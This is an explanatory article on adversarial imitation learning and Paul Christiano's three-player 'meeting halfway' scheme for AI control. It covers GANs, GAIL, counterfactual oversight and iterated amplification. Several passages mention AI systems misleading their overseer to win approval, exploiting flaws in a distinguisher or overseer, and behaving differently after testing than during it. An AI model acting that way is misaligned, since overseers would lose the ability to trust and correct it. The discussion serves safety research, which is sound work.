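# Adversarial Imitation for AI Control: Training an AI to Pass for a Human Operator

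## Imitation learning and the game between an imitator and a distinguisher

In imitation learning, a machine learning system learns a task from examples of someone doing it rather than from a score or a list of rules. Adversarial imitation is a version that uses two models. The imitator produces behaviour, and the distinguisher guesses whether a piece of behaviour came from the imitator or the human. Training rewards the imitator when the guess is wrong. In 2015 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a form of adversarial imitation as a method of AI control, by which he meant getting AI systems to do what their operators intend. In his scheme, described in the essay *Mimicry and meeting halfway* on the website Arbital, the human operator is also a player and does the task in a way the machine can copy.

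### Learning from demonstrations

*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines imitation learning as the attempt to acquire a policy by observing one or more proficient agents. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each available action in the current situation, or state. The data usually pair what the expert observed with what the expert then did. By design, the learner does not aim to outdo the expert, and it may also learn any mistakes in the demonstrations.

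Imitation learning is also used well beyond robotics. Christiano (2016) argued in *How common is imitation?* that most machine learning at the time was imitation, even if it wasn't called that, because object recognition systems copy the people who labelled the pictures and translation systems copy human translators.

The most direct way to imitate a human is likelihood training. The designer collects the human's choices and trains the model to assign them high probability by maximising the sum of log q(a|s), where q(a|s) is the model's probability for the action a that the human took in state s. Roboticists call this behavioural cloning. For language models, it is usually called supervised fine-tuning, and the state is the text so far and the action is the next word or word fragment. The same method works for text of any length because the model's probability for a passage is the product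 of its probabilities for each word given the words before it.

Likelihood training is simple and stable, but it has a known weakness when one action affects the next situation. Ho and Ermon (2016) write in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that cloning tends to succeed only with large amounts of data, because errors compound. Suppose a cloned driver drifts slightly towards the kerb. The human who supplied the data rarely drove that close to it, so the model has few examples to learn from and is likely to make a larger mistake, which takes it further from anything in the data. The training score doesn't reflect this problem, because it covers only the model's choices in situations that the human reached.

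A second difficulty is deciding what counts as a close copy. Goodfellow (2016), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, gives an example from video prediction. A model was trained to predict the next frame of a turning head by minimising the squared difference between the predicted and actual frames. Several next frames were possible, so the model produced something like their average, and the ears practically vanished. Likelihood training can avoid this averaging if the model can spread its probability over several distinct answers. But any similarity measure fixed in advance gives some differences more weight than others, and the designer may have chosen those weights badly. Groß, Gu and colleagues, in *Generalizing GANs*, note that predefined similarity measures give inaccurate models for some problems of inferring a system's behaviour.

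Using a trained distinguisher can avoid both difficulties. It learns from examples which differences reveal the machine, so nobody has to specify them. It can also assess how the imitator behaves in situations caused by the imitator's own errors. Groß and colleagues compare this to the Turing test, in which an interrogator questions a human and a machine and must say which is which, except that here the interrogator is a program that learns.

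### The game and its solution

The standard form of the game comes from *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014), which used it to generate images with a system called a generative adversarial network, or GAN. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to counterfeiters and the distinguisher to police, each side improving under pressure from the other.

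Let p(x) be the probability that the human produces behaviour x, and q(x) the probability that the imitator does. The distinguisher outputs a number D(x) between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that x came from the human when each source is equally likely. The two models then play over one quantity:

V = E_p[log D(x)] + E_q[log(1 − D(x))]

Here E_p means the average over human behaviour and E_q the average over the imitator's. The first term is highest when D is close to 1 on human behaviour, and the second is highest when D is close to 0 on the imitator's behaviour. Training adjusts the distinguisher to raise V and the imitator to lower it.

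In practice, training alternates between the distinguisher and the imitator. The program draws a batch of human examples and a batch of the imitator's outputs, and moves the distinguisher's weights a little in the direction that raises V. It then draws a fresh batch from the imitator and moves the imitator's weights in the direction that lowers V. Goodfellow and colleagues used one step of each per round. Early in training, the imitator is so poor that the distinguisher rejects its outputs with near certainty, and log(1 − D) is then almost flat, which leaves little slope for learning. They therefore proposed training the imitator to raise log D instead, which has the same end point and gives a stronger signal at the start.

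To find the best possible distinguisher, hold the imitator fixed and look at a single behaviour x. It contributes p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x)) to V. Setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives p(x)/D(x) = q(x)/(1 − D(x)), and so

D*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

So a perfect distinguisher's output gives the ratio p(x)/q(x), which shows how much too rarely or too often the imitator does x. For this reason, Goodfellow suggested in his tutorial that one can think of the distinguisher as a teacher as much as an opponent.

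Putting D* back into V gives the quantity that the imitator lowers when its opponent is perfect:

V = −log 4 + 2 × JSD(p, q)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far p and q each lie from an equal mixture of the two. It is zero when p and q are the same and positive otherwise, so the game has one solution, in which the imitator behaves exactly as the human does, with the same frequencies, and D* equals one half everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues proved this for models of unlimited capacity. They also proved that training reaches the solution if the distinguisher gets to its optimum at every step and the updates act directly on the probabilities q(x). Real training updates the weights of a neural network instead, so the convergence proof does not apply.

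### A worked example, and four ways to measure distance

Suppose a task has two possible behaviours, A and B. The human does A 80% of the time and B 20%. Early in training, the imitator does each half the time. The best distinguisher then outputs 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5) = 0.615 on A and 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5) = 0.286 on B. A is more likely to have come from the human, because the imitator does it too rarely, so the imitator gains by doing A more often.

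If the distinguisher stayed fixed now, the imitator would do best by choosing A every time, since 0.615 is higher than 0.286. But that would overshoot the human's 80%. A retrained distinguisher would then output 0.444 on A and 1 on B, because only the human still does B, and the imitator would do better by choosing B. The balance at 80% comes from continual retraining. Practitioners call it mode collapse when an imitator settles on a few of the human's behaviours and drops the rest.

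How well any distinguisher can do against a given imitator depends on the total variation distance between the human's distribution and the imitator's. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. With a finite list of outcomes, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences, which in the example is half of 0.3 + 0.3, or 0.3. When half the samples come from each source, the best distinguisher's accuracy is one half plus half the total variation distance, here 65%. A distinguisher reaches this accuracy by guessing "human" on A and "machine" on B, which is right for 80% of the human's samples and 50% of the imitator's.

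In general, the best guess for each x is the source more likely to produce it. Its accuracy is half the sum, over all x, of the larger of p(x) and q(x), and that sum equals one plus the total variation distance. *Mimic and Classify* (2018), a paper on statistical testing, treats this rule as folklore, and *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) derives the matching bound for real data and GAN samples. A trained distinguisher's accuracy gives only a lower bound on the distance. If it reaches 65% accuracy, the distance is at least 0.3, apart from sampling error. If it reaches only 50%, the imitator may be perfect or the distinguisher may be weak.

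The other common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which has two directions. Forward KL averages log(p/q) over the human's behaviour and is large when the imitator seldom does something the human does. Reverse KL averages log(q/p) over the imitator's behaviour and is large when the imitator does things the human seldom does. Likelihood training minimises forward KL, as Goodfellow's tutorial explains.

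These measures can rank two imperfect imitators differently. Compare the imitator that does A half the time with one that always does A, using natural logarithms:

| Measure | Does A half the time | Always does A |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Best distinguisher's accuracy | 65% | 60% |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.051 | 0.075 |
| Forward KL | 0.193 | infinite |
| Reverse KL | 0.223 | 0.223 |

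The imitator that never does B is harder to catch than the other, even though its forward KL is infinite. Reverse KL cannot distinguish the two imitators. The choice of measure would not matter for a perfect copy, since every measure would be zero, but it matters a good deal for the imperfect copies that training produces.

### From images to actions and text

In an image GAN, the distinguisher's score depends smoothly on each pixel, and each pixel depends smoothly on the generator's weights. Backpropagation through both networks therefore gives the direction in which to move each of those weights.

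Text breaks this chain because a language model computes a probability for each possible next word and then draws one at random. A tiny change to a weight alters the probabilities slightly but leaves the drawn word unchanged, and there are no intermediate values between "left" and "right" from which to compute a slope. Goodfellow listed three possible remedies in 2016: the reinforcement learning algorithm REINFORCE, a smooth approximation to the random draw, and a generator that outputs continuous values for later decoding into words. *Sample-Efficient Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial Nets* (2018) points out that the problem also arises for a robot or game player whose policy draws its actions at random. In that setting the chain also breaks at the next state, which depends on how the environment responds, because the learner usually has no formula for that response.

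Reinforcement learning does not need the missing slope. The model makes a choice and receives a numerical reward, and training makes choices with higher rewards than usual more likely and those with lower rewards less likely. In the two-outcome example, A receives a higher reward than B, so the model learns to choose A more often. The distinguisher only has to supply a score and can otherwise be a black box. Goodfellow remarked that even an image generator learns by "a strange kind of reinforcement learning", strange partly because the reward keeps changing as the distinguisher learns.

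Using a classifier as a reward is an older idea than GANs. In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano traced the idea to a 2004 method by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng. In their method, one algorithm finds a rule that separates the expert's behaviour from that of every strategy the learner has tried, and another searches for a new strategy whose behaviour the rule classifies as the expert's. Abbeel and Ng used only rules that add up weighted features of the behaviour. Ho and Ermon replaced the weighted sum with a neural network, and their method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), became the model for most later work of this kind.

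GAIL repeats a short cycle:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record the states it visits and the actions it takes.
2. Update the distinguisher to separate these state–action pairs from the expert's.
3. Score each of the policy's actions by how expert-like the distinguisher finds it and what follows from it, and update the policy by reinforcement learning, limiting how far it can move in one step.

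Ho and Ermon use the opposite labels, so D close to 1 means "imitator", and they train the policy to minimize log D. In the notation used above, the reward is −log(1 − D), which grows as the distinguisher assigns a higher probability to the human having acted. The third step deals with compounding error, because an action that looks fine in itself but leads to states the expert never visits is penalized for the low rewards that follow. At the solution, the policy matches the expert in how often it visits each state and takes each action there.

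Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a three-dimensional humanoid figure run. On the harder tasks it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, however few demonstrations it had. On the humanoid it equalled the expert at every dataset size, while behavioural cloning never got above 60%. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one task, Reacher. Although GAIL generally needed few demonstrations, it needed a great deal of practice in the environment, roughly as much as reinforcement learning had needed to train the experts.

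Those experts were trained policies, not people, and the experiments compared task scores. The results are good evidence that a distinguisher's output can serve as a reward for sequences of actions, but they do not show how closely the method can reproduce human behaviour, which is far more varied.

### AI control in 2015, and where opinions divide

In Arbital's *Scalable AI control*, Christiano defined the AI control problem as making AI systems do what people want, as well as their capabilities allow. The term has since shifted, and this 2015 sense is closer to what people now call alignment. When Filan (2021) interviewed Christiano for a podcast, the introduction described his work as aligning machine learning systems with human interests. *Don't call it AI alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reserves "AI control" for keeping the ability to control AI systems or restrict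 their capabilities.

Christiano wanted methods that would keep working as AI systems improved, and it was not obvious that plain imitation would. A human driver takes hundreds of milliseconds to react to brake lights even when expecting them, and a system that copies the driver also copies the delay. The appeal of imitation was safety. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Christiano described a "copycat" that does what it predicts its user would do, so it would not plan to seize power unless its user would. He then rejected this guarantee because a machine that cannot match a human exactly must fall short in some way, and its behavior depends on how it falls short.

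Much of the later disagreement concerns that shortfall. Some researchers think likelihood training gets close enough to human behaviour and that a second model adds instability for little gain, while others expect the adversarial signal to correct errors that likelihood training leaves alone. Researchers also disagree about how much a distinguisher can detect, particularly when the differences between human and machine rarely show, and about whether retraining it stops the imitator from exploiting its flaws or only leads the imitator to exploit different ones. Christiano's addition raises the question of whether an operator can make a task easier to copy without doing it worse. Even an imitator that passed every test might be unsafe, since people sometimes do harmful things and a machine that passes for human during testing may act differently afterwards.

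## Christiano's proposal, in which human and machine both try to fool the distinguisher

### When a close copy is the wrong one

Christiano started with the copycat. Its main attraction, he wrote in Arbital's *Against mimicry*, is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". That would rule out most catastrophes without designers having to foresee each one.

Christiano thought several common objections to the copycat had reasonable answers. A user is never in the machine's position, but the user can operate the machine by remote control, so that human commands and machine outputs have the same format. The machine then predicts those commands from its own sensor readings. People are also bad at some tasks that machines do well, such as controlling every joint of a robot, but the machine can copy a person who has help from a simpler AI that handles the basic movements. Predicting a human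 may also seem a roundabout way to solve a problem, but the predictor can use ordinary AI techniques, such as running a planning algorithm to predict which plan a person will choose.

The objection he took most seriously concerns machines that cannot match the human. His example is a robot learning to stack blocks. The human stacks them in about 3 seconds in 95% of trials, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail almost exactly as the human does. Anyone training this robot would want it to stack slowly, but the human never stacks slowly and does sometimes fail.

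Suppose a distinguisher sees single trials, half from each source. If the robot always fails, the best strategy is to guess "human" after a quick success and "robot" after a collapse. This is right for every robot trial and 95% of human trials, or 97.5% overall. If the robot always stacks slowly, the distinguisher can identify it by the extra time and is right every time. A robot rewarded for fooling the distinguisher therefore does better by failing.

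Christiano noted that other natural measures also favour failure, including the chance that robot and human do the same thing and the KL divergence between them. The figures for three possible robots agree, taking the reverse form of KL:

| Robot's behaviour | Chance of matching the human in a given trial | Best distinguisher's accuracy | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
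| Always fails | 5% | 97.5% | 0.593 | 3.00 |
| Fails 5% of the time, otherwise stacks slowly | 0.25% | 97.5% | 0.658 | infinite |
| Always stacks slowly | 0% | 100% | 0.693 | infinite |

The distinguisher is equally accurate against a robot that always fails and one that fails 5% of the time, but the score used to train the robot still favours failure. A perfect distinguisher gives slow stacking a score of 0, because only the robot does it. It gives a collapse a score of 0.05/(0.05 + f), where 0.05 is the human's failure rate and f is the robot's, and this never drops below about 0.048. Failing therefore scores higher than slow stacking at every stage of training, and the robot ends up failing every time.

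Forward KL is infinite for all three robots because none of them ever stacks quickly. Likelihood training would still push the robot towards failing, because the failures are the only human trials the robot can make more probable.

Deleting the human's failures from the data would not solve the problem. The distinguisher would then identify the robot every time, whether the robot failed or stacked the blocks slowly, so training would not favor stacking over failing. A designer could instead write a measure of similarity that rates a slow success as more like a quick success than like a collapse, but such a measure is much harder to write for an essay or a piece of advice than for blocks.

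If the human slows down, the ranking changes and stacking the blocks becomes the better way to pass for human. Say the human now takes 10 seconds and still fails 5% of the time. If the robot does the same, the distinguisher can't tell them apart, so its accuracy is 50%, which is chance. Its accuracy would be only 52.5% against a robot that never dropped a block, but 97.5% against one that always failed.

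### The game with three players

Christiano first considered replacing direct imitation with maximisation. A designer could infer the human's goal and train the machine to achieve it, or have a person rate how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour and train the machine to get high ratings. He thought this was a sensible response, and the only one anyone understood at the time, but he wanted to avoid some of maximisation's problems.

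*Approval-directed agents* describes a machine that estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action after long consideration, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Such a machine might find an action that earns a high rating by misleading the overseer. Christiano therefore thought that approval suited weak reasoners, which are unlikely to fool anyone, and that imitation suited reasoners powerful enough to copy a human well. He expected practical systems to fall between the two. A machine that was very strong in some respects and subhuman in others might be able to manipulate its user but not imitate them.

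The procedure in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* is meant for this case. Christiano summed it up in *Reward engineering* as the standard adversarial game with one change, which is that the operator does the task "in a way optimized to fool the distinguisher". The longer essay gives the players names:

- Hugh, the operator, always does the task. Within that limit, he tries to make his work look like Arthur's.
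- Arthur, the imitator, has no separate information about what the task is. Training rewards it only when its work passes for Hugh's.
- Eva, the distinguisher, examines the work and guesses who produced it.

The task might be to write an explanatory document of a certain quality and clarity. Hugh knows what he is trying to produce and shows it through his examples, so nobody needs a formal test of whether a document meets the standard.

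In this proposal, Hugh and Arthur both change their behaviour, whereas in an ordinary GAN the human data are fixed and only the imitator changes. With a perfect distinguisher, Hugh and Arthur jointly lower the Jensen–Shannon divergence between p and q, where p can be any behaviour of Hugh's that accomplishes the task and q can be any behaviour Arthur can produce. The divergence can reach zero only if those two ranges overlap.

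The players repeat the game, with plenty of time to adjust to one another, until Eva cannot tell Hugh from Arthur, Arthur cannot look like Hugh, or Hugh cannot look like Arthur without failing at the task. The scheme has worked if Eva cannot tell them apart. Hugh always succeeds at the task, so if Arthur were failing, an Eva who could tell success from failure could distinguish them reliably.

Eva's guesses train Arthur, as in any GAN, and also show Hugh what he must change. To use them, Hugh has to understand what they are based on. Christiano suggested giving him detailed feedback so that he could learn by trial and error, building Eva as a transparent model, or training it to explain its judgments. If Eva were a linear model, Hugh might read off the weight on each feature. He might also need other AI assistants to help him find suitable behaviour.

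Christiano later acknowledged that finding a way to do a task within the machine's abilities may be much harder for the operator than doing the task, because it can require a deep understanding of what the machine can and cannot do. He added that it was far from clear that the procedure would work.

### What the two players can do in common

If the game succeeds, Arthur ends up as capable as what Christiano called the "intersection" of Hugh and Arthur, which may be much weaker than either. The overlap has to exist at every level of the task. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, their intersection cannot move at all.

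The exact definition depends on Eva. Take all the ways of accomplishing a task X, and suppose that Eva learns a rule dividing them into a set H, which it labels human, and a set A, which it labels machine. The rule blocks the pair if both of these conditions hold:

- Hugh cannot learn to accomplish X in any of the ways in A.
- Arthur cannot learn to accomplish X in any of the ways in H.

The intersection of Hugh and Arthur can accomplish X if Eva cannot learn any rule that blocks them.

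In the block-stacking example, the blocks can be stacked quickly or slowly. Suppose the human can't stack slowly, perhaps because an unsteady hand knocks the tower over. Then the rule "quick is human, slow is machine" stops the pair from fooling Eva, and training fails even though both can stack blocks. If the human can stack slowly, no rule stops them. The human can pass for the robot by stacking slowly when Eva labels slow stacking as machine behaviour, and the robot already passes for the human when Eva labels slow stacking as human.

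Christiano derived the definition by asking what one could conclude from a failure. Suppose Hugh tries to train Arthur to do X and Arthur still fails. Hugh succeeds by construction, and Eva can tell success from failure by assumption, so Eva can tell Hugh from Arthur. Eva's rule must therefore meet the blocking condition, dividing the ways of doing X so that Arthur can find none on the human side and Hugh can find none on the machine side.

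The intersection depends on what Eva can observe. If Eva saw only the finished tower, it could not learn to tell the human and the robot apart by speed, and a slow robot would pass without any help from the human. If Eva could hear the robot's motor, the human could not help the robot pass just by slowing down. A less observant distinguisher makes more tasks learnable, but only because it checks less of what the machine does.

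Christiano thought that, in one sense, no scheme could do better, because if the intersection cannot learn a task, it seems natural to say that the machine cannot do the task in a human-like way. He insisted on human-like ways because, as he explained in *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning*, a more liberal system would try to work out what the expert really wanted and might then pursue it by very different means. He did not trust such inferences to judge strategies wildly different from the expert's own. He preferred a conservative system, which requires that a human first be able to do the task in substantially the same way. The drawback is that the machine cannot use an effective method that no human can imitate, unless the operator gets some help.

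The derivation assumes that Eva can learn to tell successful work from failures. Otherwise, Arthur could pass by producing failures that Eva mistook for successes. Christiano also assumed a learning algorithm that can learn to accomplish X. He expected Eva and Arthur to need roughly equal strength, based on early experiments with GANs. Arthur learns little from Eva's guesses if Eva is much stronger, and can pass with poor work if Eva is much weaker.

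Some of this adjustment may happen informally. Christiano pointed out in Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* that researchers who use imitation learning already tend to choose tasks their systems can manage and demonstrate them in ways the systems can copy. He wanted to make the process explicit so that people could study in advance how it would change as AI systems grew stronger and human involvement grew more costly.

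### The earlier algorithm behind the game

The same essay matches the three players to the parts of the 2004 algorithm that GAIL built on. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a machine to learn tasks such as highway driving, in which people trade off many aims but find it hard to say how much weight they give each one. They described each moment by k features, numbers between 0 and 1 that record, for example, whether the car is in the right-hand lane or has just hit another car. For any strategy, they added up each feature over time, counting later moments less, to get a vector of totals μ. They assumed the expert's aims were a weighted sum of the features, with unknown weights w*.

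Their algorithm keeps a list of strategies, starting with a random one:

1. Find the weights w, with length at most 1, that give the expert the largest lead over the best strategy on the list. The lead is t = max over w of the smallest value of w · (μ_E − μ_j), where μ_E holds the expert's totals and μ_j those of strategy j.
2. Stop if t is no larger than a chosen tolerance ε.
3. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the strategy that scores highest under w, add it to the list and start again.

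Eva finds the weights, using the same calculation as a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap. Arthur does the reinforcement learning, and Hugh is the expert.

When the algorithm stops, some mixture of the strategies on the list has totals within ε of the expert's. To follow a mixture, the machine picks one strategy at random at the start of each run and uses it throughout. The mixture's performance differs from the expert's by w* · (μ − μ_E). Since w* has length at most 1, this difference is at most ε in either direction, whatever the expert's weights were. Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds grows only slightly faster than k/ε².

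They tested the method in a driving simulator, where one of them demonstrated five styles for two minutes each. In the "nice" style, the driver avoided collisions above all, and in the "nasty" style the driver hit as many cars as possible. The machine learned both. On the collision feature, it scored 0.0001 in the nice style, compared with the teacher's 0.0000, and 0.133 in the nasty style, compared with the teacher's 0.117. It matched some other features less closely. In the nasty style, for example, it scored 0.320 for driving in the middle lane, while the teacher scored 0.467. They also chose by inspection which of the learned strategies to report. The experiment shows that the method can learn quite different aims from short demonstrations, and that it will copy dangerous driving as readily as safe driving.

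Abbeel and Ng's guarantee assumes that the machine can optimise any weighted sum of the features as well as the human can, in which case some mixture always matches the expert. Christiano was interested in machines that cannot do this, like the slow robot. He adds a step in which Hugh looks at a rule that Eva has learned and Arthur cannot satisfy, then changes his own behaviour. In a video game, for instance, Hugh might stop collecting an item that Arthur cannot reach.

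We can also see from Abbeel and Ng's algorithm why Eva has to remember Arthur's old strategies. Suppose Arthur has two bad habits and can suppress only one at a time. If Eva trains only on Arthur's latest work, it learns to spot the first habit, and Arthur switches to the second. Eva then learns to spot the second and forgets the first, so Arthur switches back. This can go on forever, with Arthur fooling Eva after each switch. If Eva trains on every strategy so far, it learns to recognise both habits, and switching no longer helps. The algorithm does this by comparing the expert with the whole list of past strategies in each round.

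Christiano treated the contest as a game between two sides, with Hugh and Arthur as a team against Eva. The game is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss. Answering the opponent's last move is a poor way to learn such a game, so he recommended multiplicative weights, which here amounts to training against all past strategies equally and adding a reward for unpredictable play.

In a two-sided zero-sum game, the order of moves makes no essential difference if the players are good enough to anticipate each other. Eva can therefore settle on a rule before Hugh starts work, which makes his job easier because he can study that rule instead of every rule she might learn. Christiano also expected strong learners to need fewer rounds, since they could work out where the game was heading without playing it many times. He counted this in favour of the scheme because human time would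 become relatively more expensive as AI improved.

### Checking a small share of decisions

A game that needed Hugh for every decision would save no labour, so for everyday use Christiano relied on what he called counterfactual oversight. *Human in counterfactual loop* describes a system that has a very small probability, say 0.001%, of consulting a person each time it has to act. Whether or not it consults anyone, the system does what it predicts the person would have said. One person can therefore oversee many machines and spend minutes or hours on a decision that a machine made in a second. Christiano also proposed to study the idea under a $50,000 Future of Life Institute grant, *Counterfactual Human Oversight*.

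The checks have to be unpredictable. In ordinary machine learning, the situations a system meets in use may differ from those in its training data, which may make it behave worse. *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes how random checks remove this difference. The system first commits to a decision, and a random draw then determines whether that decision becomes training data. If the system cannot predict the draw, its training cases cannot differ noticeably from the rest.

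When the procedure is combined with the three-player game, Arthur receives enough information to understand the situation and proposes an action x. Usually the system carries it out. Occasionally, at random or because another AI suspects a mistake, the system pauses before acting and contacts Hugh. He studies the situation without seeing x. Eva receives the same information, also without x, and Hugh can question Eva to learn how it is likely to judge. He then chooses his own action, x′, which should reflect what he wants done and look like Arthur's work. Eva then sees x and x′ together and guesses which is which. Eva gets 1 for a right guess and −1 for a wrong one, and Arthur gets the negative of Eva's score.

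Arthur chooses x to maximize the expected payoff, assuming the check will take place. If Eva guesses correctly with probability a, the expected payoff is 1 − 2a. When the block-stacking robot faces a quick human, its expected payoff is −0.95 if it always fails and −1 if it always stacks slowly. When the human slows down, the expected payoff from always failing is still −0.95, but the expected payoff from always stacking slowly rises to −0.05.

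With a check rate of 0.001%, 99,999 of every 100,000 actions go ahead without human review, so random checks would probably miss a rare disaster. Protection comes mainly from what Arthur has learned to do when a check is possible, and from the second AI that looks for suspicious cases.

Judging one action at a time is also harder than judging a finished piece of work. In *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning*, Christiano noted that a distinguisher may easily tell a winning sequence of moves from a losing one but still be unable to tell a good move from a bad one. He suggested that the operator and the imitator both give a reason for each step, so that the distinguisher has more to examine. In Go, for example, a player could choose a move and also predict which groups of stones will survive.

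### Why Christiano expected the scheme to be safer

Arthur is rewarded for passing for Hugh, and Eva for guessing correctly. Neither is rewarded for how well the task goes or what happens in the world afterwards. Christiano argued that a system that maximises some result, such as profit, has a reason to search for any action that increases it, including actions its designers would never accept. He thought a "carefully engineered catastrophe" much less likely without that kind of search.

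In this scheme, Hugh still has to work out how to do the task well. He does all the optimising for results, while Arthur searches only for behaviour that resembles what Hugh chose to do.

The remaining risk is a catastrophe that nobody planned. Hugh is very unlikely to take a catastrophic action, so if Eva is intelligent enough to recognise the consequences, it can treat them as evidence that the action came from Arthur. Suppose Hugh would take a certain disastrous action once in a billion decisions and Arthur would take it once in a thousand. A perfect distinguisher would put the chance that Hugh was responsible at about one in a million, which gives Arthur an incentive to avoid the action. The system can also block any action that Eva rates as probably Arthur's.

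The point about rewards follows from the rules of the game, but it covers only what training encourages, and a trained system may behave differently. The point about catastrophes depends on how well Eva can foresee the results of an action, a condition Christiano included. It also depends on Arthur having a real chance of passing. With payoffs of 1 and −1, Arthur loses as much for a harmless giveaway, such as stacking slowly, as for a disaster. If Eva was going to catch it anyway, causing a disaster would not lower its payoff. Hugh gives Arthur a better option by making acceptable behaviour easier to copy, so his cooperation matters for safety as well as for performance.

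### Going beyond human ability

A machine that can do only what a human can do would have limited uses. Christiano wrote in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* that many researchers concerned with AI safety had taken little interest in imitation for this reason. To address the limitation, he proposed giving the operator AI assistants.

First, a machine learns to imitate an unaided person. The person then takes on harder tasks with several copies of the machine as assistants, and a new machine learns to imitate the person and assistants working together. The new machine can in turn serve as an assistant. A chess player, for example, might want assistants that evaluate moves or point out the important features of a position, so the player would have to demonstrate those skills as well as choose moves. Christiano thought this process could in principle go far past human level, but he called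 it a "big open question" whether it could make full use of the available AI abilities.

He also saw that the human might become unnecessary. If the player trains a move evaluator by a fixed mechanical routine, the process can amount to adding a person to Q-learning, a standard method by which a machine learns the value of each move from experience. A convincing demonstration would have to show that the person contributes enough to justify the great expense.

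*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) developed the idea into a training method called iterated amplification. For tasks too complicated for a person to demonstrate or judge directly, the method builds a training signal by combining solutions to easier parts.

Assistants help with one limit of the three-player game, since a person with the right tools may be able to reproduce a machine's methods. But they also make imitation harder, because a single machine is less likely to match the assisted human as that human becomes more capable. The problem with the blocks then returns. Christiano later said this case was his main reason for arguing against mimicry.

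One alternative is to train the machine by reinforcement learning to earn high ratings from the assisted human, but it may then find actions that exploit a flaw in that overseer. In an online discussion of this danger, Christiano named meeting halfway as one possible defence. Another was to start reinforcement learning from a policy trained by imitation, with a KL penalty to keep the machine close to that policy. He thought both might help, though neither would be straightforward.

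Christiano was more concerned that developers would have to fix the overseer's flaws in any case. To compete with other systems, an AI would need to search through many possible actions while in use and pick the one with the highest estimated value, and that search could also find a flaw. The person he was debating replied that this search would probably be safer than the one in training, because the overseer would know the particular situation and could limit how many actions to test. Christiano put most of his hope in security amplification, a proposed way of combining systems into an overseer with fewer exploitable flaws than the human it started from.

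## Whether a demonstrator can make itself easier to imitate

### The star the machine cannot reach

In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano used a video game to explain how a human can make a task easier to copy. The human player sometimes collects a star, which the imitator cannot learn to do. The distinguisher learns the rule "if it collects a star, it's a human", so the imitator is rewarded only for collecting stars. The imitator may then score very few points because it keeps trying to collect them, even if it could have scored as highly as the human.

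The human can respond by no longer collecting stars, so the distinguisher has to retrain on whatever differences remain. If the imitator scores fewer points than the human, the distinguisher can use the score to tell them apart, and the imitator gains by playing better. The human loses whatever the stars were worth. If they were worth 50 points in a game of 1,000, both players can end up scoring 950. If they open the next level, the human cannot finish the game without them, and a change of style won't help.

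Christiano suggested that operators could find out what gives them away by playing the game and watching what makes the distinguisher guess "human". That may be enough for a star. But a distinguisher that reads essays may rely on a faint pattern of word choices, and a writer who learns about the pattern may still be unable to avoid it.

Christiano expected difficulties even in games, because a human and a machine may take different kinds of routes through the game world. He suggested letting the human steer the machine's own character with commands such as "move to point X". He also suggested recording a human route and using gradient descent to find a nearby one that the distinguisher classifies as the machine's. Someone would then have to check that the altered route still completed the task.

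### When the teacher sees more than the student

Most of the relevant experiments come from robotics and navigation, and their demonstrator is itself a trained model. Researchers train a "teacher" in simulation with information such as the exact position of every obstacle. They then train a "student", which may have only a camera, to copy it. The student lacks information more than skill, but as with the star, the teacher does things that the student cannot reproduce.

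*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game called Poisoned Doors. In a version with four doors, one door gives a reward of 1 but needs a code, which a player can find only by trial and error. Of the other three, one gives a reward of 2 and two give −2 each, and their positions change every game. The teacher knows which door gives 2 and opens it. A student that copies the teacher without this knowledge picks one of the three at random, for an average reward of −0.67. It never learns the code, because the teacher never enters it.

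Weihs and colleagues proved that this happens in general. The best copy averages the teacher's choices over all the situations that look alike to the student. They called the resulting difference between teacher and student the imitation gap. In another experiment, they varied how far the teacher and student could see on a grid. Students learned a nearly optimal strategy when the teacher saw as far as they did, but a much worse one when the teacher saw even slightly further.

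That result supports using a demonstrator who works within the student's limits, but Weihs and colleagues kept the same teacher and changed how the student learns. Their method, ADVISOR, trains an extra copy of the student purely by imitation. The real student imitates the teacher where this copy can reproduce the teacher's action, and elsewhere relies more on reinforcement learning from the task's reward. In Poisoned Doors, ADVISOR achieved an average score of 1, the highest possible, while pure imitation scored −0.59. A group of methods that learned from recorded demonstrations, including GAIL, scored −0.09, which suggests that adding a distinguisher is not enough by itself to overcome an unsuitable teacher.

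*Impossibly Good Experts and How to Follow Them* (Walsman, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies teachers whose extra information lets them get more reward than any student could. Its method also keeps the teacher fixed. It trains a "follower" to copy the teacher and an "explorer" to seek the task's reward. The follower's estimates of which situations are promising guide the explorer. Walsman and colleagues report better results than several strong alternatives in the grid worlds of Minigrid and the first-person game environment Vizdoom.

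Both methods need a numerical reward for the task. Christiano's scheme is also meant for tasks without one, where a student that cannot copy the human would have nothing else to learn from.

### Teachers trained to be copied

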